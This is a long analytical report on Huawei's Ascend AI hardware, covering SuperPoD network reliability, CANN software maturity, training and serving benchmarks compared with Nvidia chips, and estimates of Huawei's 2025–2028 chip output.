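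An operator would therefore keep a model's experts within one pod of 1,024 chips, and current models fit easily. A model with 10 trillion weights, the size for which Huawei is promoting the 960E, takes up 10 terabytes at one byte per weight. About 70 Ascend 950DTs can hold that, though serving many users takes more. Training usually needs around 16 bytes per weight, because the system also stores corrections and running averages, so this model would need about 160 terabytes, or 1,100 chips. There is a good case for domains of around a thousand chips, but less reason to build domains of eight thousand.

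Workloads that move a lot of data between distant chips gain least. Processing very long texts is one example, since the chips that share a text no longer fit in one rack. In Liao and colleagues' simulation, doubling the bandwidth between racks made training 1.85 percent faster for texts of 64,000 tokens or more. Jobs can also lose performance if no single rack is free and the operator has to spread them over several.

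Training newer mixture-of-experts models could be harder than the simulations suggest. The largest models Liao and colleagues tested had 16 and 32 experts, and they assumed tensor parallelism would cause most of the traffic. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 is based, with 256 experts per layer and without tensor parallelism. A much larger share of its traffic went between experts. Liao and colleagues say that UB-Mesh can support such models by sending data along several paths at once, but they did not report a test of this.

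### Failures

A system with many parts fails often, even if each part is reliable:

**time between failures of the system = time between failures of one part / number of parts**

If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has a failure every 26 minutes. Training usually stops when a part fails, and the cluster goes back to its last saved state and repeats the lost work.

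Liao and colleagues estimated failures in the network of an 8,192-chip system:

| Failures per year | UB-Mesh | Non-blocking network |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical cables | 5.8 | 13.8 |
| Optical links | 1.6 | 574 |
| Small switches | 81 | 18 |
| Large switches | 0.6 | 27 |
| Total | 88.9 | 632.8 |
| Average time between failures | 98.5 hours | 13.8 hours |

If each repair takes 75 minutes, UB-Mesh is available 98.8 percent of the time and the non-blocking network 91.6 percent. Finding faults within 10 minutes and moving the work within 3 minutes would raise UB-Mesh's availability to 99.78 percent.

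The table's figure of 1.6 optical failures a year for UB-Mesh looks too low. With 93 percent fewer optical modules, it should have about 40. The average time between failures would then be 69 hours, still five times as long as in the non-blocking network. The Atlas 950 probably has more optical failures than that, because it uses optics between all its cabinets.

The estimate also leaves out the chips, their memory and the software. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 is a better guide to the total. According to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), Meta's cluster of 16,000 Nvidia chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a full Atlas 950 would be interrupted about every six hours, and a cluster of half a million chips about every six minutes. At those rates, a cluster couldn't train a model unless it could keep going after failures.

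Huawei's UB-Mesh design includes a spare 65th chip in each rack. If a chip fails, the spare takes over its work, and the failed chip's neighbours reach the spare through a switch instead of a direct link. This is slightly slower and requires about 1.5 percent more chips, but it keeps all 64 positions filled. When a link fails, the system directly notifies the chips that use it, so they can reroute sooner. For the Atlas 950, Xu said the network could identify an optical fault and switch to another path in around 100 nanoseconds, too fast for the software to detect.

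Huawei is also reducing the number of optical parts. The 5,500 Hi-ONE units in the 960E replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), which carries Huawei's press release. That is about as much power as a CloudMatrix 384 uses. If 1 percent of the optical parts failed each year, annual optical failures would drop from 480 to 55. Huawei claims only a doubling of the time the whole system runs without a fault, so most of the remaining faults presumably come from other parts.

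Huawei gives the 960E's availability as 99.8 percent, or about 17 hours of downtime a year, which is good for a single system. But if systems fail independently, all 125 in a cluster of that size would be working at once only 78 percent of the time, so a job that large needs spare SuperPoDs as well as spare chips.

### What Huawei has delivered

Huawei first showed a working Atlas 950 to the public in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 陶 reports that it had 16 cabinets and 1,024 chips, and that Huawei said it could grow to 8,192 chips. The system on show was the size of one UB-Mesh pod, and a single pod doesn't need the large switches that connect pods.

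Atlas 950 systems were in commercial use by September, but their size is unclear. 董 and 白, writing for the state news agency Xinhua, give 1,024 chips as the maximum for the 950 generation. Huawei was still advertising 8,192 in the spring, according to AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing* (2026). Huawei may have reduced the maximum, or Xinhua may have described the version that customers can buy now. Huawei has similarly not explained what happened to the 15,488-chip design now that it has the 960E. The 960E has 4,096 chips and is only as fast as a full Atlas 950 at FP8.

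The older system is much better established. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with Ascend 910Cs by September. 陶 had put the number at just over 750 in the summer.

Huawei Cloud began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September, on the schedule in TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), and opened the service to foreign customers two months later. The first cluster built from 950DTs started work in mid-November in a coastal city in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and also serves foreign customers. At September's price of 250,000 yuan per chip, that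 would buy at most 4,000 chips, about half the number in a full Atlas 950, even if none of the money went to the building or the network.

Huawei also plans to connect SuperPoDs into far larger clusters. Xu announced an Atlas 950 SuperCluster of 64 full SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips, for the end of 2026. A scale-out network would connect the SuperPoDs using either a standard protocol or a version of Huawei's Unified Bus that runs on ordinary Ethernet switches. In September 2026 Huawei said that Ascend 960 systems could form clusters of 512,000 chips with two layers of switches, and up to a million with a more complex layout, according to 凤凰网's *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (2026).

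These figures are the maximum sizes the network design allows, not what customers have ordered. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full SuperPoDs. A single SuperCluster would need 1.6 times that output. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would fill only about 20 SuperPoDs.

### Other Chinese supernodes

Huawei's competitors are also building supernodes, mostly smaller ones. In September 2025, Alibaba presented its Panjiu AL128, which has 128 AI chips in one rack. That November, Baidu announced the Tianchi 256 for the first half of 2026 and the Tianchi 512 for the second half. Each is named for the number of Baidu's own Kunlun chips it connects. The server maker Sugon put 640 chips in a single rack, the scaleX640, and in December 2025 showed a cluster of 16 such racks with 10,240 chips. 陶 reports that ZTE, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX exhibited supernodes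 at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

Alibaba and Sugon keep the domain to one rack, as Nvidia does, which makes the rack harder to power and cool. If each of Sugon's 640 chips drew 500 watts, the chips alone would need 320 kilowatts, more than twice what an entire NVL72 rack uses.

Huawei also sells the Atlas 850E, a simpler, air-cooled system that fits in ordinary racks. 陶 says customers can join up to 96 chips this way, while Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* gives a maximum of 1,024 for Huawei's smaller systems. A company that wants to run models in an existing data centre may find a supernode of that size more useful than one that fills 160 cabinets.

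## Software and results from real training and serving

Chinese companies have trained large language models from start to finish on thousands of Ascend chips. Huawei has also run DeepSeek's R1 model almost as fast per chip as the best published results on Nvidia's H100. But most of these measurements come from Huawei or its partners, and the leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips.

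Software can change a chip's speed as much as a new hardware generation does. In a SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, an Nvidia GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Each user received about 35 tokens a second in both cases.

### What CANN has to do

Developers usually write AI models in PyTorch, a framework that represents a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the chip needs a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. Nvidia's CUDA provides kernels and the tools to write new ones, and CANN does the same for Ascend.

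*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an Ascend core as having a unit that multiplies matrices (tables of numbers), a second unit for simpler arithmetic and an engine that moves data. A good kernel keeps all three busy, for example by fetching the next block of numbers while the chip multiplies the current one. The matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, according to Huawei's Pangu team in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), so it wastes work on matrices that don't fill whole blocks. A matrix 100 numbers wide would take up seven blocks, which have room for 112, and about 11 percent of the work would be wasted. CANN can also fuse several operations into one kernel, which avoids sending intermediate results to memory and back.

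CANN's second job is to overlap communication with calculation. Suppose a chip calculates for 10 milliseconds and then exchanges results with its neighbours for 4, leaving its arithmetic units idle 29 percent of the time. If the software splits the work into four pieces, the chip can send each finished piece while it calculates the next. It then waits only for the last exchange, which takes 1 millisecond, and the idle share falls to 9 percent. The Pangu team split the work into four pieces this way and cut the waiting time to about a quarter.

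The software must also recover from faults. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a full Atlas 950 would stop about every six hours. If the software saves the model every 30 minutes and needs 15 minutes to restart, each stop wastes half an hour on average, which adds up to 8 percent of the cluster's time. Saving every 10 minutes and restarting in 3 would reduce the loss to about 2 percent.

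### Why CANN lags behind CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and Huawei released CANN in 2018. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's lead to its work with frontier AI companies, whose demanding use of the hardware exposes slow kernels and other bottlenecks. Nvidia then fixes them in software or in its next chip. Outside programmers also tend to write new kernels for Nvidia chips first, because most of them use those chips.

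Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, describe moving existing programs to CANN as "almost friction-free". *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) gives a more mixed account. Its developers trained and served the model, which interprets and generates images, entirely on Ascend chips. Adding one line redirected the program's CUDA calls to Ascend. But the developers had to rebuild part of the image decoder because it relied on an attention kernel that doesn't exist for Ascend. They also replaced the kernel for the model's experts because the original used Triton, a language for writing kernels. The specially tuned kernels that make a model fast may therefore not move as easily as ordinary PyTorch code.

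vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, supports Ascend through a separate plug-in that rewrites large parts of vLLM. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* warns that the plug-in offers only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the set of supported features varies by version. Operators may therefore have to wait for a new feature to reach Ascend or write the Ascend version themselves.

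Huawei is trying to catch up by getting outside developers to help improve its software. It has released the source code of many CANN components, is adding Ascend support to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, and has committed tens of thousands of chips to the effort, according to Epoch AI. With the source code, labs can fix slow kernels themselves, and Chinese labs have good reason to, since they can't simply buy more compute. They also publish much of their work, so one lab's improvements can help the others.

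The Ascend 950 should make this easier because it can run many small threads, as Nvidia's chips do. Programmers can translate a CUDA kernel for the 950 without redesigning it around long rows of numbers, but they still have to tune it to the chip's memory and block sizes. The change doesn't help the million or more older Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025.

AI may also reduce the work of developing kernels for Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) cites two systems, AscendCraft and AscendOptimizer, that write or tune them automatically. Nvidia's programmers can use similar tools, but Huawei has more kernels still to write.

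### How to measure utilization

For a training run, utilization is

**utilization = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak speed per chip)**

Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion weights and uses 39 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight, or 234 billion per token. The Pangu team processed 1.46 million tokens a second on about 6,000 chips, or 342 petaFLOP/s. The team planned the model for the Ascend 910B, which has one die. If that chip's peak is 0.39 petaFLOP/s, half that of the two-die 910C, the cluster's peak is 2,340 petaFLOP/s and training used 15 percent of it.

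The team reported 30 percent. Part of the difference probably arises because the six-operation rule omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. For texts of 8,000 tokens, attention could increase the number of operations by half. Huawei also sells slower versions of the 910B. With the extra operations and a peak of 0.3 petaFLOP/s, the formula gives 29 percent. Utilization figures from different companies are only roughly comparable because they depend so much on what each laboratory counts.

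Tokens per second per chip is a safer measure for comparing models of similar size. Pangu Ultra MoE reached about 240. DeepSeek said that training V3, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active, took 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. That is about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, more than six times the Pangu figure.

Most of that gap comes from the hardware. The H800's 16-bit peak is about 2.5 times the 910B's. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in FP8, which the 910B doesn't support, and FP8 doubles the H800's peak. Together, these account for a factor of about five on paper.

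### Training runs on Ascend

| Model | Published | Weights (active per token) | Ascend chips | Training tokens | Reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 | 13.2 trillion | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion (39 billion) | about 6,000 | – | 30% |
| TeleChat3-MoE | December 2025 | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | thousands | – | – |
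| TeleChat to Xing4 | November 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 | – | – |

The Pangu team trained the first model, described in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), in pipelines of eight stages. Each stage held some of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. The last stage has to wait until the first batch has gone through the other seven, and the early stages run out of work at the end. The idle share is

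**idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)**

where p is the number of stages and n the number of batches. With 8 stages and 16 batches, it is 7/23, or 30 percent. The team then divided each chip's layers into six smaller groups, so a batch moved on after a sixth of the work and each wait was a sixth as long. The idle share fell to 7/103, or 6.8 percent.

That brought utilization to 43 percent. Fused kernels, better overlap and other changes raised it to 52 percent, a gain equivalent to adding 1,700 chips. Huawei's figure is high compared with the 38 to 43 percent Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s. But the H100's peak throughput is much higher, so an H100 at 40 percent utilization does about twice as much work as a 910B at 52 percent.

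A mixture-of-experts model is harder to run efficiently, because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Pangu Ultra MoE started at 18.9 percent. The team's published gains imply the following steps:

| Change | Utilization afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Saving memory with less recalculation | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 24.3% |
| Sending instructions to the chips faster | 28.2% |
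| Fusing more kernels | 30.0% |

The biggest step was reducing delays in the server processors that send instructions to the Ascend chips. These processors sometimes fell behind, and because the chips have to wait for one another, one slow server could hold up the whole cluster. The team removed unnecessary synchronization, tied programs to particular processor cores and queued instructions in advance. China Telecom's engineers faced the same problem, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) and *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

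The Pangu team also expanded the cluster from about 4,000 chips to 6,000 between the starting point and the final result. The cluster's speed rose 2.4-fold, from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens a second. The extra chips contributed a factor of 1.5 and higher utilization a factor of 1.6.

To speed up training, the team moved busy experts between chips, which improved utilization by about a tenth. It rejected an easier method, used by some developers, that limits how many tokens each expert can handle and lets the rest skip that expert. This would have skipped about 8 percent of tokens in a model of this size, and in smaller tests it made the model worse.

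Huawei's engineers also designed the model to suit the chip. They narrowed the options to about 10,000 designs and simulated how fast each would run. A 61-layer design trained nearly 15 percent faster than an otherwise identical 66-layer one. *TeleChat to Xing4* also tests how a shallower network with wider expert layers would run on Ascend. A lab that designs a model for Nvidia chips and later moves it to Ascend would probably get lower utilization than Huawei did.

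The resulting model was good for its time. In Huawei's own tests, Pangu Ultra MoE scored 81.3 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 79.8 and 65.9 percent. R1 came out in January 2025, so these scores don't show that Ascend chips can train a frontier model of late 2026.

### China Telecom and other developers

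The TeleChat models are better evidence that companies other than Huawei can train on Ascend. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained an early version on 640 Nvidia A100s. It then moved to a cluster of up to about 8,000 Ascends, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). Huawei engineers co-wrote *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, so Huawei still took part in the work.

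That report describes "near-linear scaling", meaning that twice as many chips do nearly twice as much work. This suggests that the network performs well, but a cluster can scale well even if every chip in it has low utilization.

The training run in *TeleChat to Xing4* used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, which have a combined peak 16-bit throughput equal to that of about 6,500 H100s. This was a serious training cluster, but small compared with the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier model. The model also has only 17 billion active parameters, fewer than half as many as Pangu Ultra MoE.

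Zhipu, one of China's leading laboratories, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips. iFlytek, a speech technology company, says it trains its Spark language models on domestic hardware. Huawei, China Telecom and iFlytek all have commercial or political reasons to use Chinese chips even if Nvidia's would be faster. Their runs are evidence that training on Ascend is possible, but they are little help in judging whether it is the best choice for a laboratory that also has Nvidia chips.

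### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues served R1 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384, with 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared their results with figures that DeepSeek and the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, had published for Nvidia chips. All the systems ran the same model, but Huawei's used 8-bit integers and handled different requests from the others.

| System | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) | Delay per token in decode |
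|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | 56 ms |
| DeepSeek benchmark, H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 | 50 ms |
| DeepSeek live service, H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms |

The 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed in both stages. Huawei's headline prefill result of 6,688 tokens a second is higher, but it assumes that every expert gets exactly the same amount of work. SGLang would reach 7,417 on the same assumption. DeepSeek's benchmark may also come from a nearly ideal balance of work across experts. Beating DeepSeek's live service in a controlled test is a much weaker result, because the live service had to handle real users.

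Zuo and colleagues emphasise tokens per unit of peak computing speed, a measure on which Huawei's system beats SGLang on the H100 by 18 percent in prefill and 17 percent in decode. The comparison is fair for prefill, which is limited by computing speed, and Huawei's software did well there. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has almost as much of that as the H100. Huawei's system produced 607 tokens a second for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with 648 for SGLang and 694 for DeepSeek's benchmark, which put it 6 to 13 percent behind.

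Huawei's best kernels are nearly as efficient as the best ones for Nvidia chips. In a compute-bound test, Huawei's attention kernel reached 65.4 percent of its Ascend chip's peak speed, while DeepSeek's kernel for the Nvidia H800 reached 66.7 percent. With enough effort, engineers can evidently get most of an Ascend's speed for one important operation. A laboratory that often changes its model has to repeat that effort for each new operation.

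The number of users a chip can serve depends heavily on how long they are willing to wait:

| Delay limit per token | Users per chip | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 20 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 41 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 67 | 538 |

Serving each user 3.3 times as fast reduces a chip's total output by 72 percent. Speed matters for AI agents, which may generate many thousands of tokens before they finish a task.

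These decode results also depend on the system guessing one token ahead and checking the guess in the next step. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70 percent of the guesses would be right, and SGLang's result uses the same assumption. If real text is harder to predict, both systems will be slower.

Using 8-bit integers did little harm to accuracy. Across 16 tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Huawei's version of R1 never scored more than 0.8 points below DeepSeek's own service.

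There is much less independent evidence. Epoch AI considers the results from production workloads insufficient to conclude that Huawei's systems make up for its weaker chips. The CloudMatrix test also dates from June 2025 and compares the 910C with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Nvidia was already selling the faster Blackwell generation by then and has since brought out Rubin.

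### DeepSeek's experience with Ascend

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI treats this as a sign of CANN's immaturity, though unreliable chips or links could also have stopped the run. Huawei published both Pangu papers the same year, but its team could design the model to suit the chip and had inside knowledge of CANN, advantages that DeepSeek lacked.

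DeepSeek kept working with Huawei on serving. In 2026 it released a model that The Straits Times described as tailored for Huawei chips, which does not mean DeepSeek trained it on them. *SLAI T-Rex* describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD, updating all of their weights. Post-training refines a model after its original training and usually takes much less compute.

DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting its V4-Pro service, and that the price should fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes arrive in quantity, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). DeepSeek and Huawei plan to design an Ascend supernode together and tune it for long texts.

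Those chips are meant for the data centre DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. At Huawei's September price, the planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost about $6 billion. If each used as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, they would draw about 230 megawatts. The site's planned capacity is on the scale of a gigawatt, which would leave room for many more chips, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026).

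The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) reports that Huawei's production capacity will determine how quickly the chips are installed. 凤凰网 adds that filling the order could take more than a year because Huawei is short of memory and has other customers to supply.

Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as serving, but DeepSeek has no plans to train on it for now, 凤凰网 reports. Serving is easier than training to move to a new chip. Engineers can tune the kernels for one finished model and use them for months, while researchers keep changing a model they are training. A failed chip can stop an entire training run, but during serving it interrupts only some users' answers. Small numerical errors are also more dangerous in training because they can build up over weeks.

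### What the leading laboratories train on

The Straits Times reported in September that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips. This fits Epoch AI's finding that they are using more domestic chips but choose Nvidia when they can get it. Smugglers also still bring some of Nvidia's best chips into China, in quantities The Straits Times calls modest. Buyers would have little reason to risk buying smuggled chips if Ascends served them equally well.

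This evidence is limited because laboratories seldom publish a full list of the chips they use, and a company with smuggled chips has good reason not to. Supply also affects which chips laboratories use. Most already own Nvidia chips and software written for them, and the 950DT became available only in the last quarter of 2026, so no laboratory could yet have trained on tens of thousands of 950DTs.

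Limited supply does not fully explain DeepSeek's decision, however. The company expects to receive 160,000 of these chips, many times the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3, but still plans to use them only for serving.

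## Estimates of China's total output of AI compute

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to more than 800,000, and forecasts for 2026 run from 250,000 to 2 million. The figures vary partly because some count dies, some count packaged chips, and some count only the chips that Chinese memory can support. Epoch AI, which has published the most detailed model, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined peak speed of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

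### From dies to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's FP8 speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s. The Ascend 910C has no FP8 hardware, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

| Chip | Compute dies | H100-equivalents per chip | Per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 2 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
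| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

A 910-series die therefore counts the same whether Huawei packages it alone or in a pair, so reports that give only the number of dies are easy to convert. A 950 die counts for less because it is smaller.

These figures are all peak speeds. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest 79 percent. On that basis, each 910C in the estimates below provides about a quarter less compute than its specifications suggest.

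### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

The lowest figure came from the US government. In June 2025, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also reports the 200,000 figure.

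Bloomberg's sources, in the report that Gulf News reprinted, used the same number, 200,000, only for the 910Cs that Huawei was ready to sell to customers by the end of the year. They said Huawei had reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. They put all Ascend production at up to 1 million dies, including stock.

SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's output by counting the available dies and HBM stacks and taking whichever would run out first. Patel and colleagues concluded that HBM limited Huawei to 805,000 chips, and called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They thought Huawei could have made 1.175 million with enough HBM. It is unclear how they got that number, because they also estimated that SMIC's dies alone would have been enough for almost 1.5 million chips.

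McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, used a middle scenario of 400,000 910Cs and a high scenario of 800,000. The middle figure is the top of the range given by people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire described the high figure as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also says SemiAnalysis forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but seems to have confused this with the 250,000 to 300,000 chips that Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support in 2026.

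| Estimate for 2025 | Packaged chips | Compute dies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | up to 200,000 | up to 400,000 | up to 158,000 |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 300,000 910Cs, plus others | up to 1 million | up to 394,000 |
| McGuire, middle | 400,000 | 800,000 | 315,000 |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 631,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 575,000 |

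The Commerce Department's row assumes that all its chips are 910Cs. If some were 910Bs, the totals would be lower still.

Two of these estimates are much closer when expressed in the same units. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips are 2.7 times Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs, but only about 1.5 times Bloomberg's total once its remaining dies are included. The government's figure still looks too low, because the market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025 alone, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Kessler may have meant only what Chinese factories could make, without the stock of TSMC dies. Epoch AI now puts the 2025 total at 800,000, so what McGuire treated as an extreme case has become the usual estimate.

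According to a press report cited by the House Select Committee on China (2025), estimates of Huawei's Ascend capacity played a part in the White House's decision to allow H200 sales.

### Forecasts for 2026

| Forecast for 2026 | Published | Packaged chips | Compute dies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 500,000–600,000 | 0.20–0.24 million |
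| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 700,000 | 1.6 million | 0.52–0.63 million |
| McGuire, middle | December 2025 | 1 million | 2 million | 0.65 million |
| McGuire, high | December 2025 | 2 million | 4 million | 1.29 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 1.5 million | 3 million | 0.88 million |

Bloomberg forecast 1.6 million dies, while Epoch AI forecast 1.5 million chips, which contain nearly twice as many dies. Most of the dies in Epoch AI's forecast are the smaller ones used in the 950, so the difference in compute is less than the difference in dies, between 40 and 70 percent.

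Bloomberg's total consists of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 units of a new four-die chip due in late 2026. Huawei's new chip for late 2026 turned out to be the 950DT, which has two compute dies. Bloomberg's sources may have also counted the smaller input/output dies, or Huawei may have dropped a four-die design. The range in the table covers both possibilities.

SemiAnalysis's forecast is so low because it counts only Chinese HBM. On that part, the two forecasts are close. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, or 32 million gigabytes. The 950DTs with Chinese memory in Epoch AI's forecast would need about 29 million gigabytes, including the memory lost in failed packages. The other 1.26 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast use old stock, smuggled HBM or ordinary DRAM.

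### How Epoch AI's model works

For chips with Chinese HBM, the model multiplies and divides five quantities:

**compute = HBM wafers × working memory per wafer × Huawei's share ÷ memory per chip × speed per chip**

The calculation for 2026 goes roughly like this:

1. CXMT should be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would be 360,000 in a full year. But it reaches that rate only in December, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Epoch AI says that these two corrections divide the result by four, which leaves 90,000 wafers.
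2. With 500 memory dies per wafer, stacks of eight and an overall yield of 25 percent, 90,000 wafers provide 1.4 million working stacks.
3. Huawei gets 75 percent of them, or 1.05 million. XMC's much smaller output brings the total to 1.2 million stacks.
4. Each 950DT needs four stacks, so that is enough for 300,000 chips. One package in five fails, which leaves 240,000.
5. At 0.505 H100-equivalents each, they add up to 121,000.

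Step 2 uses a round number of dies and SemiAnalysis's yield for CXMT's HBM3 instead of Epoch AI's exact inputs, but the result matches Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips.

Epoch AI assumes these chips are a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, with the same bandwidth as the 144-gigabyte version. The smaller version probably uses stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, which suits CXMT's current abilities. If Huawei put 144 gigabytes in every chip, the same memory would be enough for only 160,000 chips.

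The other sources of memory add much more:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably ordinary DRAM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stock, stretched by smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

The largest row is Huawei's own sales target for the 950PR, as reported by Tom's Hardware, rather than a calculated estimate. Epoch AI points out that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total is also a Huawei target.

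Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output in a similar way, from the world's HBM production and Nvidia's share of it, which it puts at 52 percent in 2026. Its estimate of 23 million H100-equivalents implies that Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each. If Nvidia made only B300s and Rubins, about a quarter would have to be Rubins to reach that average. With 10 percent Rubins, Nvidia's output would be 17 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's would be 5 percent of that, while with 40 percent, Nvidia's would be 29 million and Huawei's would be 3 percent of that. How fast Nvidia can ramp up Rubin therefore affects the ratio between the two companies' output about as much as most of the uncertainty about Huawei does. Within Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's.

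Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Its 1.5 million chips would have the same total bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or 5 to 6 percent of the total for Nvidia's 2026 chips.

### 2028 with Chinese memory alone

For later years, Epoch AI's baseline includes only chips with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. The comparable figure for 2026 is 121,000, or 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output, so Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's would double. The 4 percent figure for 2026 is higher because it also includes chips with foreign HBM.

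The growth comes mainly from more wafers. With the same five-month lag, SemiAnalysis's capacity forecasts imply about 725,000 HBM wafers for chips finished in 2028, eight times as many as for 2026. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls to 65 percent in the model. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main chip in 2028 to be the Ascend 960, with 288 gigabytes of memory and about the speed of an H100.

Making a million of those chips from 725,000 wafers would require an overall HBM yield of about 44 percent, if one package in five still fails. Huawei would make about 570,000 H100-equivalents if CXMT's yield stayed at 25 percent, and about 1.6 million if it reached the 70 percent that SK Hynix achieves. CXMT's yield is therefore one of the most uncertain inputs, but at any plausible yield Huawei would make no more than 2 percent of Nvidia's expected output by this route.

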